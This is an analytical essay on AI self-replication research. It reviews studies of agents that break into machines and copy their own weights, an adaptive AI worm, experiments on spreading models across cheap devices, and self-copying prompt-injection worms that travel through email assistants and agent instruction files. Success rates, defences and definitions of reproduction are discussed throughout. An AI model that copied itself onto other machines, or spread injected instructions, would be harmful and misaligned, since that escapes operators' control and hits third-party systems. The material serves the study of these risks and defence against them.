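In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues reported agents that copied their own weights. In a further 2025 study, according to Air and colleagues, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts. It already had access to the machine that received the copy, so it had to move and start its files but not break in.

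Black and colleagues' benchmark, RepliBench (2025), tests the parts of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on a new computer, and staying there for a long time. No task runs the whole sequence. They tested five leading models and found that none was then a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 families, but a pass meant at least one success in ten tries, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of single tries would pass that often.

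SOCK, also from 2025, grades models on two scales, one for replication and one for persistence.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined breaking in and copying into one test with eight milestones. A run succeeds when it reaches the last milestone, where the new model answers requests, even if that model can't go on to copy itself. They tested that ability separately.

### How often the copies worked

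Air and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt. Each target machine had a web application with one easy flaw and no further defences. These are some of the results against the first target, with the rates over all runs worked out from their counts:

| Model directing the agent | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
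| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring ability, because a model that refuses the task may still be able to do it. Someone who wanted to release a worm could also look for a prompt that the model accepts.

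The samples are small. With 16 successes in 48 runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes from about 22% to 47%, so the tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that the two are equally capable. The set-ups also differed. The Qwen agents handed the copying to a second agent with a fresh context window, while Claude and GPT did everything in one session with a different harness.

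The success rate rose with each of these Claude Opus versions. In the same test, Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6 in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded.

For the Qwen models, copying was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target in 81% of runs but installed a working copy in only 13%. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 64%, but the second agent found the model's own files in only 26%. Unlike von Neumann's machine, which has a fixed copier, these agents have to work out in each run how to copy themselves.

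To test whether the copies could reproduce, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine after a successful run and started a new run from it against a different target. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of runs succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third. The researchers' own software started each generation in these runs. When the agents had to start the next generation themselves, 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B led to a working copy.

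The chain across four machines used Qwen3.6-27B and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with nobody intervening after the first prompt. This single run shows that such a chain can happen, but not how often. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and each had a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers had set up every machine so that the same name led to the next target, so an agent could pass on its prompt unchanged and never had to choose a target.

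Such agents could still spread with a low success rate, because a failed attempt can leave the parent running and able to try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, six attempts would produce at least one copy about 91% of the time. The number of agents would grow if each copy made more than one working copy, on average, before someone shut it down. Air and colleagues did not measure this average.

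### A worm whose copies share a model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, comes closer to measuring how a population spreads. In each of 15 trials, a worm ran unattended for seven days on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network had Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices, all with common real-world weaknesses.

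On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Its lines of descent reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. (Guan and colleagues put the share of machines exploited at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is what one gets by dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified.)

This worm used a language model to work out an attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. In three cases, it read published warnings and used them to exploit weaknesses that became public only after the model's training data ended.

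Small devices cannot run such a model, so the worm installed a copy only on the machines it took over that had a suitable graphics processor. On weaker machines it installed just the agent software, which sent its queries to an infected machine that had a model.

A copy on a weak machine would fail the Palisade test because that machine has no model to answer requests. But the copy can still attack other machines and install more copies, as its parent did. It relies on a host for reasoning, and that host is another member of the same population. This makes it less independent than a copy in the Palisade chain, where each machine had its own model and someone would have to disable every one to stop the chain. In the Toronto network, shutting down all the machines with models would leave the copies on weak machines unable to reason.

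Guan and colleagues attribute much of the worm's success to its harness. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and models of that size tend to lose track of what they have tried and lack specialised knowledge. The harness stored what the worm had found and gave the model relevant information when needed. Guan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including RepliBench, underrated small models because they did not provide this kind of support. If so, the same weights could get a very different replication score with another harness.

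### Small models on cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman write that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling every few days at best, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central point to shut off.

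Their evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the first model was Qwen3.5-9B and it installed Llama 3.1 8B.

Another experiment tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day.

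Here the researchers divided up the model themselves. If such an agent did reproduce, the whole group of boxes would be the unit that reproduces, because each box holds only a fraction of the weights. Fifteen newly infected boxes would make one new agent, so counting infected boxes would greatly overstate the number of copies.

The spreading test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, on a network closed off by a firewall. The agent started on one machine and had to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. Of the open-weight models tested (those whose weights anyone can download), only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 华尔街见闻 reports that it reached seven in the other.

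Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

### Notes for the next agent

Zhou and Freeman also made a small model better at installing other models without changing its weights. According to 华尔街见闻, when a Qwen3.5-9B agent got stuck, the harness started a new one and gave it the earlier agent's notes, including the error messages it had seen and the approaches it had tried. The first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time. Over six generations, the later ones succeeded 61% to 84% of the time.

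The researchers also gave the small model access to Claude Opus 4.8 for advice, but this did not help, apparently because the small model could not produce the right questions.

Selection can't act on exact copies of a weight file because they don't vary, but these notes differ from one generation to the next and affect how well an agent does. They are also an acquired trait, like the blacksmith's strong arms, because the harness passes on what each agent learned by trying. The agents improved because each started with more information than the one before. This was not natural selection, since better notes did not give any agent more successors.

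Selection could act on notes in a population that spreads. If copies with good notes installed themselves on more devices and took those notes along, good notes would become more common. This experiment doesn't show whether that would happen, because its six generations were successive attempts at a set-up task.

### Kurtzer's objection

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system project Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own testing software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Kurtzer concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

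He is right that there was no hacking. According to the Dispute Index, Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and treat the result as an upper bound on real-world success. They can also cite the Palisade and Toronto agents, which did have to break in. But the Palisade machines had large graphics processors, and the Toronto worm needed some of the machines it infected to have them. No experiment has yet combined breaking in with copying on a network of only cheap devices.

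The point about instructions is weaker, because the researchers wanted to know whether an agent can spread if it tries, and it would be odd to test this without asking it to try. A person who released such a worm would give it the same instructions. The result leaves open whether an agent would spread without being told to.

Testing software launched the programs, and how much that matters depends on which ones it launched. Someone has to start the first copy of any worm, but if the researchers' software had also started every later copy, the agents would have done less of the reproducing. According to 华尔街见闻, the agent started each new generation itself after the first machine.

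Kurtzer's strongest point is that this was not self-replication, because the model that directed the copying was never copied itself. GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama model on each device.

Zhou and Freeman can reply that the experiment measures how much skill the task takes, and that a model small enough for the devices could direct its own copying once it had that skill. This is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but it is a forecast that depends on several conditions. The small model would have to reach GLM-5.2's level, work at the speed of a few TV boxes, and get into devices that nobody left open.

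### When Opus installs Qwen

The same problem affects the highest number in the Palisade study, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, because Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B. In von Neumann's terms, Opus was the constructor and the Qwen agent was some other machine X, so Opus did not reproduce.

The Qwen agent that Opus installed may be able to install another Qwen agent, and if it does, it reproduces itself. Opus would then have started a lineage it does not belong to, somewhat like the "proto-replicators" in Avida, whose offspring differed from them but could reproduce.

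Such a line would continue at Qwen's success rate, which was 19% against the first target, rather than at Opus's. Opus's 81% is therefore a poor guide to how fast these agents would spread today. Air and colleagues use it instead to estimate what open-weight models will achieve when they catch up with Opus.

Opus could also reproduce without copying its weights. Suppose it installed its harness and prompt on a second machine and connected them to the same online service. Both machines would then use the same model with the same instructions, and the second could set up a third in the same way. This seems to be self-reproduction in the same sense that a Python script can reproduce without making a new Python interpreter. But the company that runs the service would be the host, and could stop every copy by closing the account.

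### Does it matter where the weights come from?

In a minority of successful Palisade runs, the agent noticed that its model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded the weights from there instead of sending its own copy to the new machine. Nobody had suggested this approach, which Opus 4.6 used most often.

If two file-transfer commands produce identical files, the new agent is the same whichever command a Qwen agent uses. There is little reason to say that the Qwen agent reproduces itself with one command and not with the other.

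A copy with downloaded weights inherits its harness and prompt from its parent, but its weights come from the site. The parent passes on only the model's name in place of the weights themselves. If someone had trained the parent further to make it better at this task, the copy would inherit that improvement only if the parent sent its own weight file.

An agent that downloads its weights also depends on the site that hosts them. If the site removed the model, new copies could not get it there, and if the site replaced the file, every later copy would have the new weights, regardless of which weights its parent had. In Webster and Malcolm's classification, this would move the agent away from reproducers that supply their own description and towards those that need help supplying it.

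### Changing one part at a time

Doubrovinski's intervention test, in which one changes part of an object and observes its offspring, can make this more precise. Doubrovinski wrote the test for patterns in cellular automata and did not apply it to agents, nor did the Palisade researchers. The table extends it to a Qwen agent like those in the Palisade chain. Its entries are untested predictions based on how the agents copied their files.

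| Small change in the parent | Offspring if the agent sends its own weights | Offspring if the agent downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| To the weight file on the disk | Inherits the change | Does not |
| To the weights already loaded in memory | Does not | Does not |
| To the harness files | Inherits the change | Inherits the change |
| To the stored prompt | Inherits the change | Inherits the change |

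The first two rows match von Neumann's distinction between damage to the tape and damage to the machine. The inference software loads the weights from the file when the model starts. If someone edits the file afterwards, the parent carries on as before, but its offspring will load the edited version. A fault in the loaded weights may change how the parent behaves, but it does not change the file.

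This suggests treating the agent's stored files as the code and its running processes as the machine. The files determine the processes, given ordinary software to run them, and ending the processes stops the copying. An agent that sends its own files therefore seems to meet the main conditions of the test.

The prompt is the least certain case because the agent can pass it on in two ways. If the agent copies the stored text with a file command, the offspring gets it exactly. If the model instead retypes the prompt from its context window, it can make mistakes or reword it, and the offspring won't get any edit to the stored text that the model hasn't read. When the agent sends its weights and harness as files, the model does not retype them.

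Von Neumann's copier reproduces damage to the tape along with everything else. The Palisade agents checked that the new model answered requests, which could reveal large changes to the weights. If someone had replaced the weight file with random numbers, the check would have failed, and a capable agent might have found the fault and downloaded a clean copy. The offspring would then have had better weights than the file its parent had tried to send.

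Doubrovinski's definition requires offspring to inherit at least half of all possible changes to the code. An agent that copied itself well could fail this condition if it repaired every fault it noticed, because its offspring would not inherit those faults. This is another reason to think the condition is too strict.

The test gives a clearer answer for Zhou and Freeman's experiment, in which the Llama model was copied but did not direct the copying. If someone replaced Llama on an infected device with a different small model that also worked, GLM-5.2 would still direct the copying from its server, and the spread should continue much as before. Removing Llama without replacing it might stop the spread, because the agent checks that the installed model runs before it starts the next generation, but any working model would pass that check.

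The agent software in that experiment is a better candidate for a reproducer. It went from device to device, and each copy could help make the next as long as the server was available.

### Is a copy with another prompt the same agent?

In the Palisade test, a new model counts as a success if it answers requests, even if it has no prompt about spreading. Such a copy can reproduce but has no instructions to do so, which makes it closer to the output of a quine.

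Requiring an identical prompt for reproduction would be too strict. The 22 versions of the Palisade prompt presented the task differently, for example as a security exercise or a benchmark, but all told the agent to break into a machine and make a copy. It would be strange to say that an agent failed to reproduce because it reworded a sentence of its prompt. The requirement would also exclude heritable variation in prompts by definition, since an agent with an altered prompt would not count as offspring.

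Cohen's viral sets allow copies to vary, because each member has to produce some member of the set, not necessarily an exact copy of itself. One could likewise define a set of agents with the same weights and slightly different prompts, in which each agent produces another member. A copy prompted only to summarise emails would fall outside the set because it would not make more copies.

This settles whether a line of agents reproduces, but "the same agent" can mean other things. Someone trying to remove a dangerous model from a network would want to find every copy of the weights, including the one that summarises emails. Someone investigating a break-in would want to know which copy did it. If two copies had identical weights, harnesses and prompts, the investigator would need a record of what each had done to tell them apart.

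### The Dalek design

*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) adds a record of this kind, among other things, to von Neumann's machine. Dalek is a design for an agent that keeps his constructor, copier and controller. Its description is a text, which it uses in the same two ways as his machine does.

Xie replaces von Neumann's optional part, D, with a language model and a compiler. The model writes new code, and any that passes the compiler's check goes into the description, so the offspring inherit it. Von Neumann expected such changes to come from accidents to the tape, whereas Dalek has a part designed to write them.

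The model can even rewrite the constructor or the software that enforces the machine's rules. The machine builds its offspring under the current rules, and the new rules take effect only in the offspring. Xie keeps the model and the compiler separate so that the model does not check its own changes. However, a compiler can confirm that code meets its rules without showing that the code is an improvement.

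Xie also requires a full list of what the host supplies. For Dalek, the host runs programs, stores files, and sends and receives messages. An offspring must run as a separate process that can outlive its parent, since Xie argues that reproduction would otherwise be no more than a function call. The Toronto worm's copies on weak machines are borderline by this standard, because each is a separate program but can reason only while another infected machine runs a model.

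Each Dalek machine keeps a ledger, a log that it can add to but not rewrite. The description specifies what the machine should be, and the ledger records what has happened to it. The ledger answers a complaint that Xie takes from McMullin, that von Neumann's model has no way to identify a machine as an individual. Two offspring built from the same description start out alike and become distinguishable as their ledgers grow.

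Dalek copies less than the Palisade agents did. The program that represents the language model sends its requests to a remote model, so copying the description copies that program but not the weights. Xie treats the model as a replaceable part, so a Dalek machine could switch to entirely different weights and still count as the same individual. Air and colleagues, by contrast, would not say that an agent had copied itself if it left its weights behind.

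Xie argues that a clear boundary also makes such agents easier to control, because people need to watch only the limited set of points where the machine exchanges messages with its surroundings. But this covers only Dalek's own messages. Xie says the machine's history leaves out any direct use of files or the network by a program inside it. The Qwen agents copied themselves with this kind of access, so a Dalek agent with the same tools could install a copy elsewhere without any entry in its ledger.

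## Prompts that copy themselves through language models

A passage of text can spread among language models without anyone copying their weights, if it leads each model that reads it to write it out again. The text is then the replicator, and the model and its harness are its host.

A prompt can copy itself through language models because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and does not reliably separate them. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the assistant may follow an instruction inside the email. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose the instruction is to include the whole passage containing it in whatever the assistant writes next. If another model reads that output, it may follow the instruction too and copy the passage again.

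A prompt that copies itself through a language model fits Fred Cohen's view that a text is a virus only relative to the machine that interprets it. The model both interprets the prompt and copies it, as von Neumann's machine does with its tape.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) compare passages containing instructions to copy them word for word to quines. Such a passage is more like a program that prints its own file, because the passage is already in the model's input and doesn't need to include a quoted copy of itself.

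### Email assistants

Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested self-copying emails in a laboratory. (Stav Cohen is not the Fred Cohen who defined computer viruses.) Slightly simplified, their condition for a self-copying prompt w is

G(a · w · b) → a′ · w · p · b′

where G is the model, a, b, a′ and b′ are any harmless text, and p is the result of some further task that w sets. The passage w has to come through unchanged while the text around it changes.

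The researchers built an assistant that stores incoming mail in a database. When the user wants a draft, the assistant searches the database for related messages and gives them to the model as context. They used 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and added one self-copying email to each employee's database. To spread, the email had to turn up in the search, and the model then had to repeat it. With 20 stored emails as context, this happened in about one in five replies.

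Most of the failures seem to have come from the search. In another test, the researchers always gave the model the passage and handed each assistant's output to the next employee's assistant. Success stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails the model received. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, it was 64% at the 20th hop. If a passage never recovers once a model has garbled it, 64% means an average loss of only about 2% per hop.

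In the published version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), each assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the work shows the attack is feasible but does not describe a worm on public email systems. The recipient does not have to click anything, but the assistant must automatically store, retrieve and process incoming mail.

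### What rewording does to the text

Models often paraphrase, which can weaken a passage that depends on exact instructions. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that loads an agent's standing instructions from files at the start of every session. In 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, the agent wrote the attacker's text into one of these files, carried out the harmful task in it after a restart, and passed the text on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5.

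They also followed 90 chains for up to five hops each:

| How the text travelled | Success per hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| Agents wrote it out in messages | 74% | 3.0 hops |
| Agents shared a link to a web page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Agents recommended an add-on package | 96% | 4.8 hops |

An agent that shares a link or recommends a package passes on only an address, and the text itself comes unchanged from a stored file. When the models wrote the text out themselves, orders softened into suggestions and the instructions became vaguer. The real difference may be larger than the difference in average chain length, because no chain could go beyond five hops.

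*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) covers a harder route, in which a prompt spreads between personal assistants that never exchange messages. An assistant reads the prompt in a document, keeps it in its memory file, and later writes it into an unrelated document, which another user's assistant reads. Rewording degraded the prompt at every hop, so the main experiments used an outside service, run by the attacker, to put a clean copy into each new document.

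The researchers argue that the assistant still replicates the text, because it drafts the message and decides to call the service. That is a reasonable account of what starts the copying, but the service supplies the exact wording, so these experiments don't show how far the text would travel if only models handled it.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) also treat rewording as the main obstacle. They produced three-hop chains within each of three agent frameworks, and one chain that crossed between frameworks. Some texts kept their intent better than others when summarised, but Zha and Wang report trends and few rates.

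### From "always" to an average

Fred Cohen's definition of a viral set requires the machine to write another member of the set every time it runs one. A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so hardly any text would meet this requirement.

If a text counted as a virus whenever a model had some chance of copying it, every text would be a virus. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible token some probability, so it could answer any text, even a shopping list, with a copy of that text.

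A more useful quantity is the average number of working copies that each copy leads to. For a set of texts V and a text v in V, let

m(v) = E[number of new texts in V that hosts write because they read v]

where E means the expected value, or long-run average. A copy works if it belongs to V too, so that it can lead to further copies.

If m is the same for every copy and copies act independently, their number follows a Galton–Watson branching process. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) explains that such a population is certain to die out if m is 1 or less, but may survive if m is greater. In its simulations of agents that start other agents, no population escaped at m = 0.9, but 21% did at m = 1.1.

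For example, suppose each email that an infected assistant writes has a one-in-five chance of infecting a new assistant, roughly the rate that Stav Cohen and colleagues found. If the assistant writes four emails before someone deletes the text, m = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If it writes eight, m = 1.6. Starting from 100 copies, the expected number of new copies in each generation is:

| Generation | m = 0.8 | m = 1.6 | m starts at 1.6 and falls by 10% each generation |
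|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 64 | 256 | 230 |
| 3 | 51 | 410 | 299 |
| 4 | 41 | 655 | 348 |
| 5 | 33 | 1,049 | 366 |
| 6 | 26 | 1,678 | 345 |

Even if each copy of a prompt produces more than one new copy on average, an outbreak is not guaranteed. If each copy goes out in eight emails, and each email has a one-in-five chance of producing a new copy, there is a 17% chance that a single copy produces no others and about a 30% chance that its line eventually dies out.

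In the last column, rewording causes the outbreak to shrink after five generations of growth, without any intervention. *EVOMAL* (2026) models self-copying content among coding agents and assumes that copies written by agents spread as well as the attacker's original. If rewording weakens the copies, that assumption makes the forecast too high.

The first two columns have the same text and model and differ only in the number of emails. So m describes a text together with its readers and the traffic between them, and the "machine" in the definition must be extended from one computer to a network.

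### Measured and assumed averages

*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to measuring m directly. In simulations with 30 agents, those infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Over half of infected agents (53%) infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read the document again.

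The *AgentWorm* estimates, from 2.0 to 4.2, depend partly on an assumption. Zhang, Wei and colleagues assumed that each agent meets five others, so they multiplied each model's success rate by five. They counted a trial as a success only if the harmful task also ran, which is not necessary for the text to spread. With Kimi-K2.5, the agent passed the text on in 55% of trials but met every condition in only 40%. Using the 55% rate would raise that model's estimate from 2.0 to about 2.8. However, the researchers expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for attention and people may intervene.

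Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold in terms of meetings. If each meeting has a chance p of passing the text on, the text tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In one set of their experiments, 88% of infected agents had stored the text in a file that the harness loads into every prompt, and these agents passed it on in 55% of meetings. The rest had stored it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. If later copies are stored in the two places in the same proportions, the overall chance is about 50%, so each infected agent must meet more than about two new agents for the number of copies to keep growing.

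### What stopped the spread

Evidence conflicts on how well warnings work. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions gave almost total immunity. In *AgentWorm*, the strongest warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. The studies used different models and texts, so they are hard to compare. Zhang, Wei and colleagues suggest that their warnings had limited effect because the model gives the warning and the attacker's text equal authority once both are in the same trusted file.

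Controls outside the model worked better in their tests. When the harness discarded agents' changes to their instruction files, the text stopped spreading altogether. Blocking commands stopped the harmful task but hardly affected the copying, so agents still spread the text without showing symptoms.

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not get self-copying text to spread through its posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-copying text but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

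Self-replicating prompts can arise in automated testing. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal system had found such prompts in simulated environments, where agents copied them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations.

### Same text, same meaning or same effect?

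Studies differ in what they count as a copy of a prompt. Stav Cohen and colleagues counted only exact strings, though they noted that a modified string might work just as well. Zha and Wang accept any "semantically equivalent derivative". In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a language model judged whether a paraphrase had kept the attacker's goal and the instructions for spreading it.

Stav Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks whether a model's output resembles its input too closely. It caught every self-copying email in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones. But the filter relies on shared wording, so a prompt that changes its wording each time it copies itself could be harder to catch.

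A text's meaning doesn't reliably show whether it will spread, either. In some of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, the text kept spreading equally well while its message changed. One message first told agents that they depended on American technology. Several hops later, it stressed their dependence on a type of processor and operating system and no longer mentioned America. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the message sometimes survived but lost the ability to spread. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants took up the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instructions to spread it.

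Fred Cohen's definition of a virus depends only on what a text does. It would put the American message and its later version in the same viral set, since each text led to another that spread. It would leave out a memory file that kept the goal but not the instructions. This is the right test, and researchers can apply it by giving the text to fresh agents and counting working copies over several generations.

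Belonging to the same viral set is a poor test of whether two texts are the same virus, because unrelated viruses can belong to one set. Chess and White's stricter definition, which requires every member to eventually produce every other, would probably separate the American message from its later version, because the later text is unlikely to lead back to the original. If the host is random, this definition also needs a minimum probability that one text produces another. Otherwise, every text would count as producing every other.

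Descent seems more useful than wording or meaning for tracing an outbreak. Two texts belong to the same outbreak if records show that a model wrote one after reading the other, or that both go back to the same source. Meaning still matters to the attacker, whose virus may spread successfully but no longer carry the intended message.

### How a text differs from an agent that copies itself

A self-copying text contains no model weights or harness, and it can run commands only through a model that reads it. It is therefore tiny and can travel wherever text can. Unlike an agent that installs its own model, however, it can spread only where models already read and write.

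The prompt contributes more to its copying than HELLO does on the machine that always writes that word, because the model has to get the prompt's text from its input, so copies can inherit edits. It also contributes more than a photocopied page does, because the model will usually stop repeating the text if someone removes the instruction to repeat it. However, the host does all the reading, writing and sending, so the prompt is a replicator but not a self-reproducer in the sense used here.

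Because of this dependence, defenders can change a model's standing instructions so that it ignores the passage, which is then no longer a virus for that host. But warning other models on the network does not change what a self-copying agent does, because the agent brings its own model and instructions.

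## Three senses of autonomy in a replicating system

Researchers often call agents that copy themselves autonomous, but the word can mean that an agent copies itself with its own machinery, that it does so without human help, or that the copying serves its own goal. A system can be autonomous in one of these senses but not the others. Under the parity rule, a pattern multiplies without human help, but the grid's rule does all the copying, and the copying serves no goal. A self-copying email may also spread without human help, but it uses other people's language models and serves the goal of whoever wrote it.

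### Whose machinery does the copying?

The strictest standard of independence comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network that produces its own components and boundary. The usual example is a cell, which makes the materials of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the machinery that makes them.

Hintze thinks language models come close to this, because they already write some of the code and training data that go into language models. A model is a file, so it also has a boundary, although it did not build that boundary itself. The comparison seems generous, because a cell replaces its own parts while it is alive, whereas a model that writes training data contributes to some later model. A running model does not normally produce its own weights, let alone the processors it runs on.

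Autopoiesis also concerns how a system maintains itself, which it can do without reproducing. A mule rebuilds its cells for decades but normally has no offspring, while a computer virus can make copies without repairing anything. Autopoiesis therefore can't be used to determine who does the copying. But it suggests a way to draw the line between a replicator and its host, which Webster and Malcolm left to whoever builds the model. The replicator could include whatever it makes or installs for itself. For a Qwen agent in the Palisade chain, that would include the weights, harness and inference software on the new machine, but not the operating system or the processor.

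The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes room for less independent reproducers. An online essay, *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, summarises the three kinds he distinguishes:

- A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, has its own machinery for reproducing.
- A collective reproducer, such as an animal, consists of parts that can themselves reproduce.
- A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, relies on reproductive machinery that is not its own.

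(This use of "scaffolded" has nothing to do with the software that people call scaffolding around a language model.)

A self-copying prompt is clearly scaffolded. An agent that installs its own weights is harder to classify. It needs file-transfer software, but that software can copy any file, so calling it reproductive machinery is odd. The Toronto worm was a mixture, because its copies on weak machines were scaffolded but the population as a whole carried its own models.

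James Griesemer, another philosopher of biology, holds that reproduction requires some of the parent's material to become part of the offspring, as happens when a cell divides. Godfrey-Smith objects that this does not fit retroviruses, which pass on a form rather than material. Software is an even clearer case, because an agent that sends its weights to another machine sends none of its hardware. By Griesemer's condition, no program could reproduce over a network. But Griesemer does not treat outside support as a defect, and he points out that living things usually develop with scaffolding from their surroundings.

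Hintze replied to demands for complete independence by arguing that nothing meets them. He credits Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* (1998) with the point that an entity can self-replicate without building itself entirely from scratch. On this view, independence of machinery is a matter of degree.

### Does a person have to step in?

In 2023, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, proposed a standard that depends much less on who owns the machinery. Its report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, uses "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean an agent's combined ability to obtain resources, copy itself, and cope with unfamiliar problems in the real world. An agent could have this ability even if it rented every computer and borrowed most of its software, as long as it did not need a person to carry out any of the steps.

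The condition about adapting distinguishes such an agent from an ordinary worm, which stops spreading when defenders fix the few flaws it can exploit. The condition about resources also requires more than copying, since an agent might have to pay for the machine its copy runs on.

METR's researchers gave four simple agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Xudong Pan and colleagues identify three of the tasks as related to copying: setting up an open model called GPT-J on a rented server, writing a language-model agent, and writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine restarts. METR's researchers, who built the four agents, warned that these tests could not rule out autonomous replication in the next generation of models. The Palisade and Toronto agents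 have since copied themselves onto machines they broke into, though they did not have to earn or spend money.

"Without human intervention" can mean that nobody helps the agent or that nobody tries to stop it. METR's definition is mainly about help. Anthropic's variant, which Pan and colleagues quote, is about what a model could achieve if nobody intervened to stop it. The Palisade chain needed no help after the first prompt, but nobody tried to stop it, so it is poor evidence of how such agents would fare against defenders.

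Someone who runs an infected program also carries out a step in the virus's reproduction, usually without knowing it. It seems right to count this as human intervention, because the virus would stop spreading if people stopped running infected programs.

A system can replicate without people even when the agent does not carry out every step. In most of the later-generation Palisade runs, the researchers' software started each new agent.

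Air and colleagues describe how AI companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay releases. Over roughly the same period, models became much better at autonomous replication.

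### Whose goal does the copying serve?

Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries to). Researchers can test capability by telling an agent to copy itself. To test propensity, they have to give it some other task and see whether it makes copies.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for agents, divides the risks of "self-proliferation" into seven categories. One is an agent dominating other agents, for example by forcing its own role or memory on them. The categories come from the behaviour of living things, and the paper mentions stretches of DNA that spread because they are good at getting copied rather than because they help the organism.

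This comparison is weaker than it looks. Such DNA exists because natural selection favoured whatever made more copies of itself. Developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, and do not normally reward them for copying themselves. If an agent makes copies of itself that nobody asked for, a more likely explanation is that the copies help with its task.

Agents already do this in a harmless way. *From Text to Life* (2024), a survey of artificial life and language models, notes that agents start "siblings" to divide a task. It calls this an early form of system-level self-replication, in which a system copies itself or its components rather than its outputs. In a typical case, a coding agent might start three more agents with the same model, give each a different file to check, and collect their answers, with the siblings ending once the work is done.

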